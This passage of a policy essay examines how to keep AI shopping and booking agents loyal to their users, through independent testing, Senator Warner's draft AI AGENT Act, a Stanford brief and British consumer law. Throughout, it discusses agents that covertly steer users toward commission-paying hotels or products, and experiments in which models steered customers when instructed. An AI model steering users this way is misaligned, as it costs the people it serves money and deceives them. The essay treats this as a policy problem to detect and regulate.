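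Testers also need an income, and the most obvious source is the companies that want the seal. This arrangement can bias the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for a random group of factories by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking some of their readings (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied with the limit, and the factories in this group then polluted less.

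Providers of AI agents could pay for the tests without choosing the tester, and a second tester could repeat a sample of them. Repeating them would be particularly easy with software, since the second tester can rerun the same requests the same week.

Consumer Reports buys the products it tests and accepts no advertising, which helps keep it independent, but its position on AI agents is a little more complicated. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI sent people to the project's second workshop, according to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, and it would be hard to develop a realistic test without their expertise. Consumer Reports also plans to build prototype agents. If one became a product, Consumer Reports would be rating its own competitors. None of this shows that its ratings would be biased, but it would do well to publish its methods and let others repeat them,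 as Greenwood has done.

Independent testing has made more progress in finance. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Finance AI Standard* sets out nine principles for AI-powered financial products, with procedures for evaluating each one, to assess whether a product is "actually working for the consumer". The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for part of it. A charitable grant creates less of a conflict of interest than a fee from a bank, but grants run out, and an agent needs retesting for as long as people use it.

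### How companies answered a published test

There has been no public loyalty rating, but a test of accuracy before the American midterm elections gives some idea of how companies would respond to one. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, commissioned a study of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took questions word for word from popular Google searches and had collected 151,872 answers by late October.

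Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated. About 6% could have misled voters, for instance by causing them to miss a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was inaccurate or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. Claude users who learned this had a good reason to get voting information elsewhere.

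NPR asked the companies about the results for its November report *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on Claude's website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Anthropic's objection that the testers hadn't used the customers' version was reasonable in principle, since ChatGPT's two interfaces differed so much in the audit by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues. A company whose agent failed a loyalty test would probably object in the same way unless the testers had used the customers' version. Testing that version is slower, and the provider can block it more easily.

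Several other groups tested chatbots on the same election, so companies could choose which results to quote. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on a September study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, a broader category than Gardner's. States United's *AI and Elections* found ChatGPT and Google's AI incomplete and inconsistent but noted that accuracy was improving. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the Washington Post had six chatbots write more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the country. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The makers of both chatbots had advertised partnerships meant to supply reliable election information.

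These errors were easy to prove, because anyone can look up whether Missouri has a Senate race. It would be harder to prove that an agent chose sponsored hotels 25% of the time instead of 20%, because the tester would have to defend a statistical argument while the company could call each booking reasonable. Microsoft also had no reason to want Copilot's answers about voting to be wrong, and lost nothing by correcting them. A provider that stopped steering users toward sponsored hotels would lose its commissions, so it would have more reason to dispute the test or wait to see whether customers read the results.

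## Legal duties of loyalty: the draft AI AGENT Act and British consumer law

Law could protect users where competition fails, because a regulator with the power to fine a disloyal provider can act even if the provider's customers never read test results. It could also help competition work by making disloyalty easier to notice and agents easier to replace. The most detailed American proposal, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, is meant to do both. The Office of Senator Mark Warner published it as a discussion draft in June 2026, and its stated purpose is "to promote competition and reduce consumer switching costs".

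### What Warner's bill would require

Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked for comments on the draft, then introduced the bill on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's entry for the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill, S. 5051, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The main parts of the introduced version, as described by the law firm DWT (2026), match those of the draft. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

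Under the June draft, every large online platform would have to maintain a connection for outside agents, and providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before their agents could use it. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply. It would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration or have an independent certifier do so. A disloyal agent might therefore operate for six months before anyone examined it.

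The draft AI AGENT Act uses the term "custodial user agent" for software that a user has authorised to deal with a large platform. The agent could not act in a way that would "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request, and it could not use the user's data for advertising. The user could not waive any of these protections, even by agreeing to terms of service.

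The wording of the first duty fits the hotel example awkwardly, because the $24 commission benefits the provider and not the software. A court would probably overlook this, and the $90 the traveller overpaid looks like foreseeable harm in any case. But the draft doesn't ban commissions or specifically require providers to disclose them. If the two hotels had cost the same, the agent could apparently have picked the one that paid a commission.

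The draft would help users most by making it easier to leave one agent for another. A user could appoint any registered agent to act for her on a platform with more than 50 million American customers, "on the same terms as a user". A platform such as Amazon could still set security standards and charge reasonable fees for heavy use, but it would have to report each refusal on security grounds to the FTC and give outside agents a connection as good as the one its own agent uses. A one-page summary by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) lists letting people "freely change AI agents" as one aim. However, the draft doesn't require the old agent to hand over what it has learned about the user. DWT also warns that compulsory access may give attackers more ways into a platform, and notes that the draft doesn't address agents that work through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

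The draft Act would do less to help users notice disloyalty. If the record of the agent's actions showed the cheaper hotel, the traveller could give it to a second agent to check. But the draft requires a record of "actions taken", and it is unclear whether this includes the options the agent rejected.

Certification might encourage more loyal rivals to enter the market, because it would give a small, unknown provider some way to prove itself. A certificate would also create a presumption of compliance that the FTC would have to rebut, so a lenient certifier could protect a disloyal provider. The draft excludes any certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. A certifier that got a fifth of its revenue from each of five providers would still qualify, although it would depend on the companies it judged for all its revenue, much like the pollution auditors in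 Gujarat.

The draft's fines could give a provider reason to be honest even if no user ever left. The FTC would have to count every affected user as a separate violation. The provider in the hotel example gains an average of $2 a month from steering a traveller. If the fine were $100 per user, honesty would be more profitable once the provider faced about a 2% chance each month of having to pay it. That threshold would be the same for a user who brings in $5 a month as for one who brings in 20 cents, whom competition alone couldn't protect.

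### The Stanford argument for a duty of loyalty

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief that Stanford published in August, argues that milder remedies would fail. Disclosure works only if users have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to if they dislike what they learn. They may also never see the options an agent passed over. Private lawsuits fail because users don't know that anything happened, and because each of them has usually lost too little to sue over. The traveller would have to discover her $90 loss and then find a lawyer willing to pursue it.

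Existing law on human agents doesn't fill the gap either. An estate agent or a lawyer already owes the client loyalty, but according to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it. The company behind the software probably doesn't owe such a duty either, because the user doesn't directly control what the company does. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly when it called Comet's agent "a tool, not a person". That helped users bring their own agents to Amazon, but a tool owes nobody loyalty, so Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose the duty on companies by statute. It would cover both the company that trained the model and the one that offers the agent to users, and would include four obligations:

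- They should disclose any significant commercial relationship that could influence the agent's decisions, such as a referral fee.
- They must not let the agent steer users toward their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They should use the data an agent gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
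- They should get her explicit approval before certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

The list starts with disclosure, which the brief has just called inadequate, but journalists and testers can use a disclosed referral fee to work out where to look, even if hardly any users read about it. Disclosure also worked well in Erlei's experiment, where customers could see each model's objective. A notice that an agent "may earn commission" gives users much less information.

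The second obligation could also help honest providers compete. A company with hidden commissions can charge less for its agent, just as dishonest sellers in the student experiment could undercut honest ones. If the law removed those commissions, loyal providers would no longer look expensive by comparison. The brief does less to help users leave, because none of its four obligations would require shops to admit outside agents.

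The proposed duty is deliberately narrow, applying only while an agent acts on authority the user has given it and within the limits of that authority. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this approach from the 1974 American law on pension plans. They would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance, where companies already manage similar duties. A user whose agent arranged a payday loan would therefore be protected before one whose agent booked a more expensive affiliated hotel, even though the hotel booking is the brief's own example of steering. Starting with the largest losses makes sense, but it leaves out ordinary purchases where each loss is small enough to escape notice.

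Because lawsuits would rarely succeed, the brief also proposes that Congress require companies to report harmful incidents to the FTC, including cases where an agent books a costly partner hotel. This should work reasonably well for mistakes, but a company that had instructed its agent to favour the partner would be unlikely to report itself.

### British regulators and the law they already have

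Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces both competition and consumer law. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (March 2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and that people may end up with products that suit them less but are more profitable for someone else. The paper doesn't propose a new duty of loyalty, because the CMA thinks steering that harms consumers' economic interests is already "likely to be unlawful".

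The accompanying guidance, the CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), tells companies that they are responsible for an AI agent as they are for an employee, even if another company built it. In one example, a service whose agent finds customers the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks the results and any links with suppliers. A summary by the law firm RPC, *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), notes that the guidance isn't legally binding, but the consumer law it explains is.

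The CMA has had stronger powers to enforce that law since April 2025. For most of the main consumer laws, it can now decide itself whether a company has broken them, fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order refunds. The OECD's *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a note by the United Kingdom, describes the first case in which the CMA used these powers to get customers refunds. Two driving schools owned by the AA, a motoring company, had charged unavoidable fees on top of their advertised prices. The AA agreed to refund more than £760,000 and was fined £4.2 million.

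Anyone could have found those fees by booking a driving lesson, whereas an outside tester may need two thousand trials to detect a modest bias in an agent. But if the CMA suspected steering, it could legally require the company to hand over the agent's instructions and the commission contracts, which no independent tester can do.

The maximum fine would deter some providers much more than others. If a large company gets 1% of its turnover from steering, the maximum fine equals ten years of gains from steering. For a small travel app that gets half its turnover that way, it equals about ten weeks of gains. Refunds would deter the app more than the fine would, because it would owe each traveller $90 for every $24 it had earned.

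A more basic weakness is that consumer law mainly covers companies that mislead or pressure their customers. A provider that clearly disclosed its commissions could argue it had done neither, yet in the bookshop experiment most customers of the labelled chatbot still chose a sponsored book. Under Warner's draft, disclosure would not be a defence if the agent's choice harmed the user.

| | Warner's June draft | Stanford brief | British consumer law |
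|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Unlawful if it harms the user | Unlawful if it materially undermines her interests | Probably unlawful if it harms her economically |
| Commissions | No specific duty to disclose | Provider must disclose | Comparison services should disclose supplier links |
| Records for the user | On request | Not among the four obligations | No specific right in the CMA's guidance |
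| Outside agents | Large platforms must admit them | Not among the four obligations | No general duty to admit them |
| Main penalty | FTC fine that counts each user | Left to Congress | Up to 10% of turnover, plus refunds |

The CMA doesn't expect enforcement to replace competition. It warns in its report that people may be unable to move their data or an agent's memory to a rival, and calls for open technical standards to prevent this. The British note to the OECD accepts that competition may fail to restrain harmful practices in digital markets, but says consumer remedies that improve information and make switching easier can strengthen competition.

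On 30 October, the CMA and the regulators for finance, data protection and communications published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) through their joint forum, the DRCF. It sets out their common position on how existing law applies to personal AI agents and how the four will work together as more people use them. The forum had sounded less comfortable with existing arrangements in April, when it said that agents were blurring who is liable, what users have consented to and how much control they have, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). A joint statement can settle which regulator handles a complaint, but it doesn't give any of them new powers.

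The regulators also want companies to consult them before launching agents. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their letter of 16 November, in which they write that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open". A week later the financial regulator, the FCA, published its own expectations. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange loans, make payments or invest for people. Britain's approach to finance may therefore end up close to the Stanford proposal, with stricter rules for an agent that finds a loan than for one that finds a hotel.

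### Objections to a duty of loyalty

A duty to serve the user's interests assumes that those interests can be identified. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, points out that shoppers weigh price and quality against status, ethics and taste, and that an agent may have to guess at the balance. A mistaken guess may then be hard to tell from a choice that favours the provider. Goodman, a law professor broadly sympathetic to the bill, considers this one of several reasons its requirements are premature.

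Regulators could avoid part of the problem by asking only whether a commission changed the agent's choice, which a loyalty test can measure without defining what makes a good hotel. But Warner's draft would also require agents to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, which this narrower question doesn't cover.

Goodman also doubts that anyone can yet audit agents as the bill requires, because a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable and a bad outcome can be impossible to trace through several interacting agents. These are serious obstacles to finding out why an agent did something, but less so to finding out which hotels it saw and which of them paid, since ordinary software can record both.

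The cost of compliance could also protect large providers from smaller, more loyal ones. Suppose that keeping records, securing data and obtaining certification costs $500,000 a year. A provider with ten million users would pay five cents per user. One with ten thousand users would pay $50 per user, out of the $60 a year it earns if each user brings in $5 a month. The June draft also counts people who run an agent only for themselves as providers, so they would have to register with the FTC. This would inconvenience people who run an open model on their own computers, who are best placed to have a loyal agent. However, small providers would gain guaranteed access to shops that could otherwise block them, and registration by self-declaration should be cheap.

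The ban on using data for advertising also has a drawback. DWT expects the bill's duties to push providers toward subscriptions and flat fees, which would give them less reason to steer users. But people who can't afford a subscription might then get a worse agent or none.

It may also be too early to legislate. The CMA describes most consumer agents so far as limited and cautious, and argues that "heavy-handed, sweeping regulation" could hold back innovation and growth. Experiments have shown that models will steer customers when a company tells or encourages them to, but not that any company sells an agent with secret instructions to do so. Lawmakers who move early can get the details wrong. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect.

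Waiting also has risks, because a lack of complaints is weak evidence when users can't see the harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare agents to early smartphones, whose apps could copy people's personal data. Apple and Google gave users proper control only after several years, a series of scandals and action by the FTC. By then an industry had grown up to trade in the data. A requirement to keep records and disclose commissions would be a modest first step and would give lawmakers the evidence they now lack.

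An American law would also depend on the FTC, which has become less independent. Goodman notes that *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) upheld the president's power to dismiss FTC commissioners, and she thinks the registration system may assume more independence than the agency now has. A provider that lost its registration would lose its guaranteed access to every large platform, so a president could use the threat of deregistration against a company he disliked. Independent certifiers would reduce this danger only slightly, because the FTC would decide which certifiers to recognise.
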